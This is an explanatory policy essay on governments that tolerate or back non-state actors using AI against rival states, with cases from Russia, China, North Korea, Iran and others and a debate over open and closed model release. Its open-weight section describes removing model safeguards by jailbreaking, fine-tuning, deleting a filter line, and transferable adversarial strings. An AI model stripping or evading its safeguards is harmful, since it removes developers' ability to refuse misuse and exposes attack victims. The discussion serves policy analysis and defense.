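# When governments tolerate or back non-state actors who use AI against rival states

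## What it means for a state to permit or back AI misuse against a rival

A government permits AI misuse against a rival when it knows that people on its territory are using AI to attack another country and lets them continue. It backs the misuse when it also helps them. The attackers are non-state actors, who work outside the government's own services. They include criminal gangs, contractors, activist hackers and firms that sell propaganda. A non-state actor is a proxy when its work serves a state that directs, supports or knowingly tolerates it. These actors often use the same general-purpose AI models as everyone else, which write text and code on request.

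Black Basta, a gang that locks companies' computers and demands a ransom, probably had two offices in Moscow and used ChatGPT to write fraudulent formal letters in English, according to a report on its leaked chats in The Hacker News (2025). German police have named a Russian citizen, Oleg Nefedov, as the gang's leader, and CyberScoop reports that Europol and Interpol have put him on their most-wanted lists. He was arrested in Armenia in June 2024 but held for only three days. Someone in the chats claimed that high-ranking officials then helped him get away.

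That story involves an American product, a group based in Russia and perhaps a favour from officials, but nothing in it shows that anyone in Moscow ordered an attack. Whether Russia protected Black Basta, tolerated it or had no part in it depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as protection or tolerance.

### Degrees of state involvement

The best-known scale for such cases comes from Jason Healey, who directed the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) criticized "attribution fixation", the habit of saying nothing about governments until forensic work has identified the attacking machines. He argued that for national policymakers, knowing who is to blame can matter more than knowing who carried out an attack, and that blame is easier to settle if they start by holding nations responsible for major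 attacks from their territory or by their citizens.

Healey's spectrum has ten bands. Two involve no proxy, because the government's own forces carry out the attack, either without permission ("rogue-conducted") or with it ("executed"). Two later works supply examples for most of the rest. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) classifies the groups that have served Russia in its war on Ukraine. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) reviews Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, which covers several countries. Neither work uses Healey's bands, so their examples fit the bands only approximately.

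| Band | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Ukraine, with Germany, raids the homes of two Black Basta suspects |
| Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to stop it and cannot | A willing police force with no one trained to trace hackers |
| Ignored | Knows of it and takes no official action | Ransomware gangs such as Conti and LockBit, which avoided Russian targets |
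| Encouraged | Cheers the attackers on and leaves the attack to them | KillNet, activist hackers whose profile Russian state media raised |
| Shaped | Gives some support to attackers who stay in charge | Politically motivated Iranian hackers who received state resources |
| Coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details | Activist groups that Russian intelligence guides for particular campaigns |
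| Ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf | Contractors whom Russian intelligence commissions for an operation |
| Integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together | State hackers who pass parts of a campaign to criminal subcontractors |

Writers disagree about where on this scale a state starts to "back" an attack. The European think tank interface counts everything from "encouraged" upwards as state-backed, so "ignored", the next step down, doesn't count. In *From Protest to Power Plant*, Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues (2025) reduce the scale to four steps (tolerated, influenced, supported, controlled). Their threshold for blaming the state varies with how much harm the attack does and how closely the attackers share the state's aims.

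Scoring a group's alignment with a state separately from the state's involvement is useful because people often infer involvement from alignment. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms*, reports that members of one Russia-based gang discussed recruiting military personnel to spy on submarine-based nuclear forces. An intelligence service would want that information too, but a target that suits a government is poor evidence that the government ordered the spying. The leaked chats are also full of boasting and abandoned plans.

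A group's placement can also change as evidence comes in, even if the group itself does not. Derbyshire and colleagues say that NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods Western websites with traffic until they fail, claims to be independent, but they suspect a deeper connection. Hakmeh and colleagues class it as largely self-directed, but cite a December 2025 US Justice Department announcement whose title includes the words "State-Sponsored".

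Maurer uses three relations instead of ten bands. Weber (2018) sets them out in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, another review of the book. In delegation, the state hands tasks to a proxy and keeps effective control of it. In orchestration, the state gives money and logistical help to a group that already shares its ideology. In sanctioning, the state ignores what the group does ("sanctioning" here means allowing, not imposing economic penalties).

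Maurer uses American contractors as his model of delegation. Mannan notes that they must staff the delegated work with US citizens who hold top-secret clearances, and that some share a building with the officials they serve. Iran's use of hackers who had previously acted on their own is an example of orchestration. On Healey's scale, delegation covers "ordered" attacks and the outsiders' part in "integrated" ones, orchestration runs roughly from "encouraged" to "coordinated", and sanctioning corresponds to "ignored". Weber doubts that the line between delegation and orchestration is so clear, since citizenship and clearance rules already select contractors for a shared allegiance.

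The lower boundary is even harder to draw. In one of the field's most studied cases, a pro-Russian youth movement knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites offline in 2007 after Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue. According to Mannan, Maurer treats this as sanctioning because the Russian government consciously overlooked it. Weber lists the same attack under "Blitz Orchestration", Maurer's term for the rapid mobilisation of patriotic hackers. These two readings of Maurer's book differ on whether Moscow overlooked the attack or mobilised the hackers, and the traffic hitting Estonian servers would have looked the same in either case.

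### Neglect, toleration and covert support

The terms neglect, toleration and support are enough for most purposes, provided they are kept distinct. The distinction between neglect and toleration comes from research on terrorism. In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) says that a regime gives passive support when it knowingly lets a terrorist group raise money, recruit or enjoy a sanctuary but does not directly aid the group. Maurer's concept of sanctioning is similar, and in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, Maurer (2018) writes of states "passively supporting" proxies.

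Byman does not count governments as passive sponsors if they fight a group and fail, as Spain did with Basque terrorism, or if they are unaware of significant support inside their borders, as Indonesia was with al-Qaeda before 2001. He also excludes governments that want to act but lack the means. All of these are cases of neglect or misfortune. For AI misuse, neglect would mean that a country has no law against the conduct, or has a law but nobody able to investigate.

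Byman does, however, count a regime as tolerating a group if it could have built the capacity to stop it and chose not to. Before September 2001, Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not oversee its charities, some of whose money reached terrorists. Many of these gaps had long been known, and the monarchy made little effort to close them. A government can therefore go from neglect to toleration just by doing nothing for long enough after someone has told it about the problem.

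A state tolerates attacks on others when it knows of them and chooses not to stop them, but gives the attackers no help. Democracies do this too. Byman's cases include the United States, where the Irish Republican Army found passive support, and Canada and Britain, where the Tamil Tigers raised money with little interference. One government can ignore one gang, pay another and arrest a third, so the label describes how a state treats a particular group rather than the country as a whole. The Atlantic Council stresses that the Kremlin does not control every cyber operation run out of Russia, where criminals without state backing work alongside hackers whom the state recruits as needed.

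The usual outward sign that a state tolerates attackers is that they avoid targets in that state. According to Communications of the ACM, Russian-speaking cybercriminals keep an informal code against hitting domestic targets, which might attract the authorities' attention. Consistent with this, IntelFusions' *Extortion crew hits Russian firms and flags who paid* (2026) counted 7,576 claims over twelve months on the websites where extortion gangs name their victims, and found Russian victims in 0.3 percent of them. This is a small firm's own tally, and it measures what criminals do, so readers can only guess from it what officials know. Gangs might also skip Russian companies because they expect smaller ransoms. The code also has exceptions. The person who leaked Black Basta's chats claimed to have done so because the gang had attacked Russian financial institutions.

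Covert support means giving attackers money, tools, targets or protection. For AI misuse, the tools could include paid accounts, computing power or a model that state engineers have adapted for the job. Protection is harder to classify, because declining to arrest a gang leader at home is toleration, while getting the leader out of a foreign jail is support.

Nefedov's release could fall on either side of that line. In the chats, the leader claimed to have contacted high-ranking officials who opened a "green corridor" out of Armenia. Computer Weekly reports that a legal deadline passed, for unspecified reasons, and he walked free that afternoon. Both accounts may be true. Computer Weekly also quotes an anonymous former associate who says Nefedov pays Russia's domestic and military intelligence services, the FSB and the GRU. If so, money flows from the gang to the state, the reverse of ordinary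 sponsorship. The Atlantic Council's *Take the bribe but watch your back* (2024) treats such payments as part of a protection racket that the Kremlin wants to maintain, even though Russia imprisoned one security officer for taking them.

State support remains an allegation in this case because a boastful criminal and an unnamed former colleague are weak witnesses. Toleration is easier to argue, at least from January 2026, when German authorities published a wanted notice with Nefedov's name and photograph. *Former Conti member, now known as “Devman,” added to Interpol’s wanted list* (Dissent, 2026) reproduces the notice. A government that finds Nefedov on its territory after that date and leaves him alone can hardly claim not to know he is wanted.

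### Open-weight and closed models

When attackers use AI, the company that made the model may be able to stop them even if the police will not. Whether it can depends on how it released the model.

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model responds to users. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a trusted partner's, and every request has to go through those servers. The developer can therefore see each request and the account behind it. It can refuse harmful requests by training the model to decline them and by adding filters. It can also revoke access by closing an account, correcting the model for all users at once or withdrawing it. Black Basta's letters passed through a service of this kind, so OpenAI had a chance to notice them, but they may have been hard to recognise as malicious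 because a formal letter in English looks like ordinary office work.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users run their copies on their own or rented machines, so the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. The copies keep the refusals trained into the model, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get round these with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaking) or remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, at minimal cost and effort. Jailbreaking works on closed models too, but their developers can watch for it and respond. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

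Licences do not fill the gap. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them after publication, because the weights are a file. If the developer deletes the original, every copy still works, and its owner can pass on more copies indefinitely. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker who prefers the old one will not.

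This contrast needs two qualifications. "Open-weight" means less than "open-source", since developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and code, which prevents outsiders from rebuilding the model from scratch. Also, not everyone who can download a model can run it. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others in July 2025. A small gang would probably have to rent hardware to run the largest, and the rental provider may ask questions.

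### The host state and the developer's home state

Two different governments can therefore be permissive. The host state, where the attackers work, decides whether they face arrest. The developer's home state, which has legal authority over the company that made the model, decides what that company must do before release and whose access it must cut off. For Black Basta's Moscow offices, the host state was Russia and the developer's home state was the United States.

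How strict a home state is depends on the date and on which risks its rules cover. A US executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI models while most of the leaked chats were being written, between September 2023 and September 2024. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and that July Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specific to such models. China's 2023 rules apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and user rights, with less emphasis on testing what advanced models can do. China is therefore permissive in the sense relevant here, even though it closely polices what chatbots tell its own public.

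| | Stricter home state | Permissive home state |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict host state** | Black Basta suspects in Ukraine, whose gang used ChatGPT under the US order of 2023 | Hackers in Ukraine running a downloaded model from China's DeepSeek (hypothetical) |
| **Permissive host state** | Black Basta's Moscow offices, using ChatGPT in the same period | A gang in Moscow running the same DeepSeek model (hypothetical) |

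Governments worry less about the top row because a strict host state can arrest people whatever software they use. In the bottom left, the remaining check lies outside the host state. American authorities cannot reach the gang, but they can press OpenAI to close the gang's accounts. In the bottom right, neither the police nor the developer prevents the misuse.

How strictly a state regulates AI does not determine whether models developed there are open or closed. OpenAI itself chose to keep ChatGPT's weights private. The European Union, whose AI Act is among the most comprehensive laws of its kind, lets developers publish model weights and asks them to put safeguards in place first. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, has reportedly committed to the Act's code of practice. If a gang in Moscow downloaded one of these models, neither Mistral nor France could switch it off,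 despite the company's cooperation and the strict rules in its home state.

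## Why governments tolerate or back attackers who use AI

A host state that leaves attackers alone usually benefits from doing so but also takes some risk. Russia's bargain with its cybercriminals and China's market in hired hackers are older than today's AI models, so AI did not create the reasons for toleration, though it can strengthen or weaken them.

### What a government gains and what it risks

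The most obvious benefit to a government is harm to its rivals. *Hand and Glove* (2025), a study from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, points out that criminals who look abroad for victims harm states that Moscow regards as adversaries. The Kremlin does not have to plan these attacks or pay for them.

A government also gains deniability. In January 2014 the FSB approached Aleksey Belan, a hacker the FBI had put on its cybercrime most-wanted list two months earlier, and asked for a way into Yahoo. US prosecutors later charged Belan and two FSB officers over the theft of credentials for at least 500 million email accounts, some belonging to journalists and officials. A break-in by a known thief looks like ordinary theft, and SWP argues that Belan's notoriety gave the officers deep cover.

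Outsiders supply skills that the state would otherwise have to train and pay its own staff to provide. The war in Ukraine strained Russia's cyber units, which made cybercriminals more useful as a comparatively cheap reserve.

People who depend on officials for protection are also loyal to them. They pay bribes, hand over stolen files and do occasional jobs because the officials who protect them can also arrest them. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study of these relationships by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a Conti gang member known as Professor, who knew that contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. Leaked messages suggest that Professor was either an informant for the service or paying bribes to avoid arrest.

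But a government that tolerates or backs these attackers takes risks. The victim state may retaliate with sanctions, criminal charges or attacks of its own. The attackers may also hit targets the government would have spared, or turn on targets at home, where the government has to deal with the damage itself.

### A simple model

One inequality can hold most of these gains and risks. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real government. A government tolerates attackers when

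b + k > qS + d

Here b is the value the government places on the harm to its rival. The burden of policing, k, covers investigators' time and the bribes, files and favours that officials would lose by arresting their clients. On the other side, q is the chance that others blame the government and S is the penalty if they do, so qS is the expected penalty, and d is the damage at home.

| Case | b | k | q | S | d | b + k | qS + d | Result |
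|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Tolerate |
| AI makes attacks more harmful and harder to blame on the state | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 2.9 | Tolerate more firmly |
| The same tools also hit targets at home | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.4 | Police |

At the starting values, the government only slightly prefers toleration, and a rival could reverse that preference by raising the penalty from 8 to a little over 9. Once AI has raised b to 5 and cut q to 0.3, the rival would need a penalty of almost 22, so a threat of sanctions that was nearly enough before is now far too weak. Damage at home can still reverse the decision, but only if d exceeds 4.6.

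Whether AI lowers q is uncertain. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects that AI could help investigators process large amounts of complex evidence, but could hinder them if many attackers use similar tools or if an attacker's AI imitates someone else's style. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable clue to who ran an operation. But a closed model leaves its developer a record of what attackers typed. Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic caught had disguised their location, but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversations with Claude, the company's model.

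The result depends on more than q. With b at 5 and everything else at its starting value, the government would choose to police only if the chance of blame rose above 0.81. So AI could favour toleration even if it made attackers somewhat easier to trace, provided that it also made them much more harmful. How much harm AI adds would have to be measured, because it can't be determined from the numbers in the table.

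The model also treats a government as a single actor with combined gains and losses. But an officer who takes a gang's bribes keeps the money while the whole country bears the sanctions, so that officer may protect the gang even when, by the inequality, the government would do better to arrest its members. Some Conti members thought Russia's intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware and that the ordinary police sided with the Americans.

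A government has reason to back attackers, rather than just tolerate them, only if it expects the extra benefit to outweigh the cost of its help and the heavier penalty if that help is discovered. The extra benefit can come from choosing the targets or from the attackers being better equipped.

### Russia's sanctuary for criminals

Russia has something close to an unwritten contract with cybercriminals. The criminals keep to their own code against attacking domestic targets, avoid harming Russian strategic interests, and occasionally do a job for the state. In exchange, officials shield them from prosecution and extradition.

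Attackers lose this protection when they travel abroad. In 2009 FBI and Secret Service agents went to Moscow expecting to watch the FSB arrest Roman Seleznev, who stole credit card data on a large scale, but his contacts inside the FSB warned him in time to escape. Five years later, authorities in the Maldives arrested him at Washington's request while he was there on holiday. An American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, and a prisoner exchange freed him in August 2024.

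SWP tries to measure the bargain with figures from EuRepoC, a European database of publicly reported cyber incidents. Of the incidents traced to Russia, only 3.6 percent had targets inside Russia. The equivalent share was roughly 7 percent for China, 29 percent for the United States and 50 percent for EU member states.

These numbers are consistent with a rule against attacking Russians, but they would be lopsided even without one. Incidents traced to Russia include the work of its intelligence services, which mostly spy abroad. Attacks inside Russia may also reach a European database less often. Russia accounts for about 2 percent of the world economy, so thieves who chose targets only by wealth would seldom hit it. By that measure, China's 7 percent is more striking, because its economy is about a sixth of the world's.

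The attackers' own code is better evidence of a rule against attacking Russian targets. Ransomware such as Ryuk, which the Trickbot gang operated, often includes a deliberate check of a computer's language settings and deletes itself if the machine appears to be Russian. Recorded Future has also found ransomware operators forbidding attacks on other members of the BRICS group, such as China, India and Brazil, which suggests that some gangs avoid countries friendly with Russia as well.

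Sanctuary is conditional, and the model roughly predicts who loses it. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex, an exchange they accused of laundering criminal money. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case and said it had arrested nearly 100 people. Yet Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against Vitalii Kovalev, whom German police name as a leader of Trickbot and Conti. Its analysts suspect the difference is usefulness, since the launderers handled only money while Conti members also passed information to the intelligence services. They treat such episodes as indicators rather than proof and allow that rivalry between Russian agencies may explain part of the pattern.

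The people this arrangement protects do use AI, as Black Basta's ChatGPT letters showed, but the link between their AI use and the state is weak. The link is stronger in propaganda. Anthropic removed an account belonging to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to write scripts and posts for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded. The material praised Russia and attacked France. Anthropic's investigators connected the operator to Wagner's former influence branch, which Russian foreign intelligence is thought to control, and called the operation state-directed.

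### China's contractor market

China pays for hacking more openly. Its Ministry of State Security draws on more than 100 companies, and finds talent and software flaws through hacking competitions and a law requiring companies to report flaws they discover. The armed forces keep the operations most likely to escalate, such as attacks on another country's critical infrastructure, under central command, while contractors handle espionage. In the model's terms, China keeps close control where S is large and hires outsiders where it is small.

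The best view of this market comes from the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, which appeared online in February 2024. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* concluded that the company had apparently compromised at least 14 governments, though outsiders had not yet established whether the files were genuine. Two i-Soon employees then told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), that the company and Chinese police were investigating the leak, which suggests that the files were real.

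The files are mostly about money and grievances. The contract to hack Vietnam's economic affairs ministry was worth about $55,000. The analyst Dakota Cary told Dark Reading that he saw this price as a sign of how many companies were competing for such work. Many of the hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024). A government that can hire contractors at these rates has little reason to employ all its hackers directly.

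In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. No court has tested these allegations, and the defendants were at large when the charges were announced. Fortune (2025) reported that China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "smear".

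The hacking in that indictment took place between about 2016 and 2023, and nothing in the charges depends on AI. Evidence of AI use in this market is newer and less certain. Anthropic describes an operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude to approach people in Syria and offer them money for reports on Uyghur fighters there. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies. The same operator wrote bids to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government bureaus, as a contractor would, but Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than a state agency.

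Another of its cases is relevant to d, the damage at home. A group of Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates, used AI agents to look for ways into about fifty organisations around the world and to gather material of interest to Chinese intelligence. One of the students was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Yet when members of the group took over from the agents and broke into networks by hand, they targeted only victims inside China. The account mentions no sponsor. If many of China's future contractors practise on Chinese victims, the third row of the table becomes more realistic.

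### North Korea's workers abroad

North Korea has so few internet connections to the outside world that investigators can trace attacks from its territory comparatively easily, so its hackers have looked for bases in China and Southeast Asia. Other North Koreans take remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities and earn money for the regime. They rely on local helpers to receive the company laptops and keep them running, and many of these helpers do not know whom they are helping. SWP reports such "laptop farms" in at least eight American states, and clusters in Britain, Poland and Romania.

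These workers are barely non-state actors, because the North Korean regime deploys them. Unusually, the sponsor and the host state are different countries. A worker who logs in from China depends on Chinese toleration, while North Korea gets the benefit. Little on the right-hand side of the model restrains North Korea. Sanctions already cut it off from most trade, so one more penalty adds little, and it has few networks at home for an attack to damage.

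Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers in this scheme had used its model Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work they were hired for. The regime once had to train fluent English speakers and competent programmers, but it can now use people without those skills.

### Iran's activist personas

Some of Iran's hacktivists appear to be government employees. CyberAv3ngers presents itself as an independent hacking group, but after it broke into Israeli-made controllers at American water utilities in late 2023, US officials said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were behind the name. If they are right, the group is part of the state rather than a proxy, and its attacks count as "executed" on Healey's scale. The false identity still gives Iran some deniability, and Iran doesn't have to recruit or control outsiders. OpenAI reported in 2024 that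 accounts it linked to CyberAv3ngers had been used to ask ChatGPT about industrial control equipment.

There is fuller evidence of AI in Iranian propaganda. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked in or for state propaganda institutions, including one that supplies Iran's cultural attachés. They used Claude to design personas and to rewrite official material to look like the work of foreign writers or independent news outlets. One user described the attachés' task as "not to be the narrator, but the director". An operation run from a seminary in Mashhad also employed dozens of real activists to repackage the security services' public reports, so it combined invented personas with real proxies. None of this work involved hacking.

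### When proxies have their own aims

A sponsor relies on attackers whose aims differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the sponsor as the principal and the attackers as its agents.

Contractors sometimes hack the wrong target by mistake. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes an i-Soon employee who told a manager that they had just hacked a university on a client's list, then learned that the client had never asked for that university. Payment by results creates a larger problem. The Justice Department says that many Chinese contractors broke into whatever they could and looked for a buyer afterwards, and that when the government did not want the data, they sold it to other customers. Schneier on Security's *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (2025) quotes one defendant,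 Yin Kecheng, who wanted to "break into a big target" and make enough to buy a car. Prosecutors also link Yin to the breach of the US Treasury in late 2024, which Beijing had to answer for even if it did not choose the target.

A contractor's attempt to avoid discovery can be more dangerous than the original theft. In April 2020 a researcher at a Chinese company, Sichuan Silence, used an unknown software flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls, then released ransomware to hide the intrusions when defenders began to clean up. The US Treasury later said the ransomware could have made an American energy company's oil rigs malfunction, endangering workers' lives. SWP concludes that officials who delegate to many contractors may accept dangers they never weighed. North Korea has had a milder version of the problem. In late 2024 some of its undercover workers, once discovered, began threatening to publish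 stolen data unless their employers paid. One security company thought they were planning their exit.

AI weakens one of a state sponsor's holds over the groups it backs, because a model can now do much of the work for which they once needed the state's money, tools or specialists. Anthropic describes a single French-speaking activist who ran Claude on stolen access keys and got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics, apparently without needing a state's help. But a model cannot protect attackers from arrest. A government that tolerates them can, even when it has nothing else to offer, so its influence over AI-equipped groups may come to rest more on the threat of police action than on support. That threat restrains a gang from hitting targets at home, but it does less to stop the gang from provoking a rival state further than the government would like.

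States may also come to need human proxies less. Lohn suggests that they could one day place AI attackers around the world, with few features linking them to whoever deployed them, as "scalable alternatives to existing proxies". Software does not seek personal gain, but it can make mistakes quickly, and someone else may be able to take it over. Replacing proxies this way would also require AI that is reliable without supervision. In the cases that Anthropic collected up to August 2026, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the proceeds.

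### Cases outside the authoritarian pattern

Democracies also use outsiders. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", whose public Telegram channel then listed Russian websites to attack. Hakmeh and colleagues distinguish such groups from malicious proxies because they act in support of Ukraine's defence, which is a judgement about their cause. On Healey's scale, picking targets for volunteers counts as coordinating them. Ukraine had clear incentives to do so, because it valued harm to Russia highly, its allies were unlikely to punish it, and Russian retaliation could add little to an invasion already under way. AI is only a plausible addition to this kind of campaign, since the volunteers' best-known tactic, flooding websites with traffic, hardly needs it.

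Governments that license spyware sellers gain an industry and grateful foreign customers. Israel's defence ministry, for example, must approve exports of Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that takes over phones. The customers choose the victims, who may have nothing to do with any rival of the licensing state. AI has already entered the wider surveillance trade. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political loyalty. Anthropic connected the account to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The product was still at the pilot stage, and the case includes no evidence that the Israeli or Singaporean government had licensed it or knew of it.

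Some governments also probably fail to stop influence firms on their territory because they do not know what the firms are doing. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with political stories that favoured different sides in different countries. The investigators found no government directing it. If the French government did not know about the sites, it did not have to weigh the risks and benefits of allowing them.

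The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are the closest example of toleration without a rival. In parts of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, criminal groups hold large numbers of workers, many of them trafficked, and make them defraud strangers online. The victims live all over the world, so the host government gains roughly nothing from harm to a rival, and b falls to zero. With the model's other starting values, the government would police the compounds unless the cost of policing rose above 4.5. The cost may well be that high, because armed groups control some of the territory and powerful local people share in the profits. Language models suit this trade because it consists largely of long typed conversations with people whose language the scammer may barely speak.

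## The case for closed models and the case for open release

When a host state chooses to leave attackers alone, the governments they attack need someone else to stop them. The company that made the attackers' AI model may be able to, if it kept the model closed. Some researchers and companies conclude that developers should not publish the weights of their most capable models. Others answer that keeping models closed would barely hinder government-backed attackers and would harm many other people. The main statements of both positions date from 2023 and 2024, when models could do much less than they can now.

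### The argument for closed release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the early case for closed models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Foundation models are general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper argued that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, because they could help someone cause serious physical harm or disrupt key functions of society, for instance by attacking an electricity grid. It did not claim that any existing model had reached that point, and it judged that open release had done more good than harm so far.

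Applied to attackers whom a government tolerates or backs, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies.
4. The host state will not police the attackers.

If all four premises hold, the developer's servers are the last place where anyone can refuse the attackers, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up that chance. Seger and colleagues defend the first three, but they write about malicious users in general, so the fourth needs evidence about host states such as Russia.

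Publishing a model is harder to undo than publishing an ordinary program, because a safety update to a model removes an ability, while an update to a program usually gives users something they want, such as protection from hackers. Seger and colleagues point out that even users who mean no harm may prefer the old version of a model, for example because they want to generate nude art.

Safeguards on open models can be easy to remove. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Published weights can also help people get past the safeguards on closed models. Researchers used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

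Open release also gives attackers models that few of them could build themselves. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, whereas anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs only one serious flaw in a power company's software might have to rent that hardware for only a few hours.

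OpenAI (2024) gave an example of what monitoring makes possible in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report on open-weight models. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI had detected several state-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations and had disrupted their activity. The company argued that it could not have done this if it had published the weights, because the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware.

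Programmers can object that publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, since many outsiders can find and fix the flaws. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, reply that the balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether outsiders can help find a fix, whether the fix works, and whether it reaches users. These factors favour defence in ordinary software, where flaws are easy to find, patches usually solve the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver them. With AI models, developers often don't understand what causes a fault, fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can make people install them on downloaded copies. They called their conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary from model to model.

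Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not accept this as evidence of safety, because by the time misuse proves a model dangerous, its developer can no longer withdraw it. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a model before the best evidence exists.

OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it profits if customers and governments think closed models are safer. It told NTIA that income was one reason it kept GPT-3 on its own servers in 2020. Seger and colleagues, who favour government oversight of risky releases, warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. But OpenAI had also published some models itself and wanted an American industry with both open and closed models.

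### The argument for open release

Defenders of open release argue that keeping models closed would achieve little and have serious downsides. They base the first claim on marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much risk open models add. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Some of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

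The marginal risk of a new open-weight model depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers would succeed 100 times a year without AI, 104 times if they could misuse only closed models, and 108 times with the open-weight models already in circulation. A new open-weight model then raises the total to 110. AI as a whole has added 10 successful attacks a year. The new model's marginal risk is 6 attacks if the alternative is only closed models, and 2 if attackers keep the open-weight models they already have.

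Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their method to two cases. The first was the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers had used tools for this for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for it maliciously. Defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. Both assumptions concern the future, so their low rating from February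 2024 should not be assumed to hold for later models. The second case was fake sexual images of real people, where they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence, which shows that the method can count against open release as well as for it.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA report for which OpenAI wrote its comment, adopted a strict version of the idea. A risk could justify restricting future models only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open-weight models already released. In the invented example, only the last two attacks would count.

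This standard can miss harm that accumulates over several releases. If five models come out in turn and each adds 2 attacks to the total, each one looks almost harmless, but together they add 10. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

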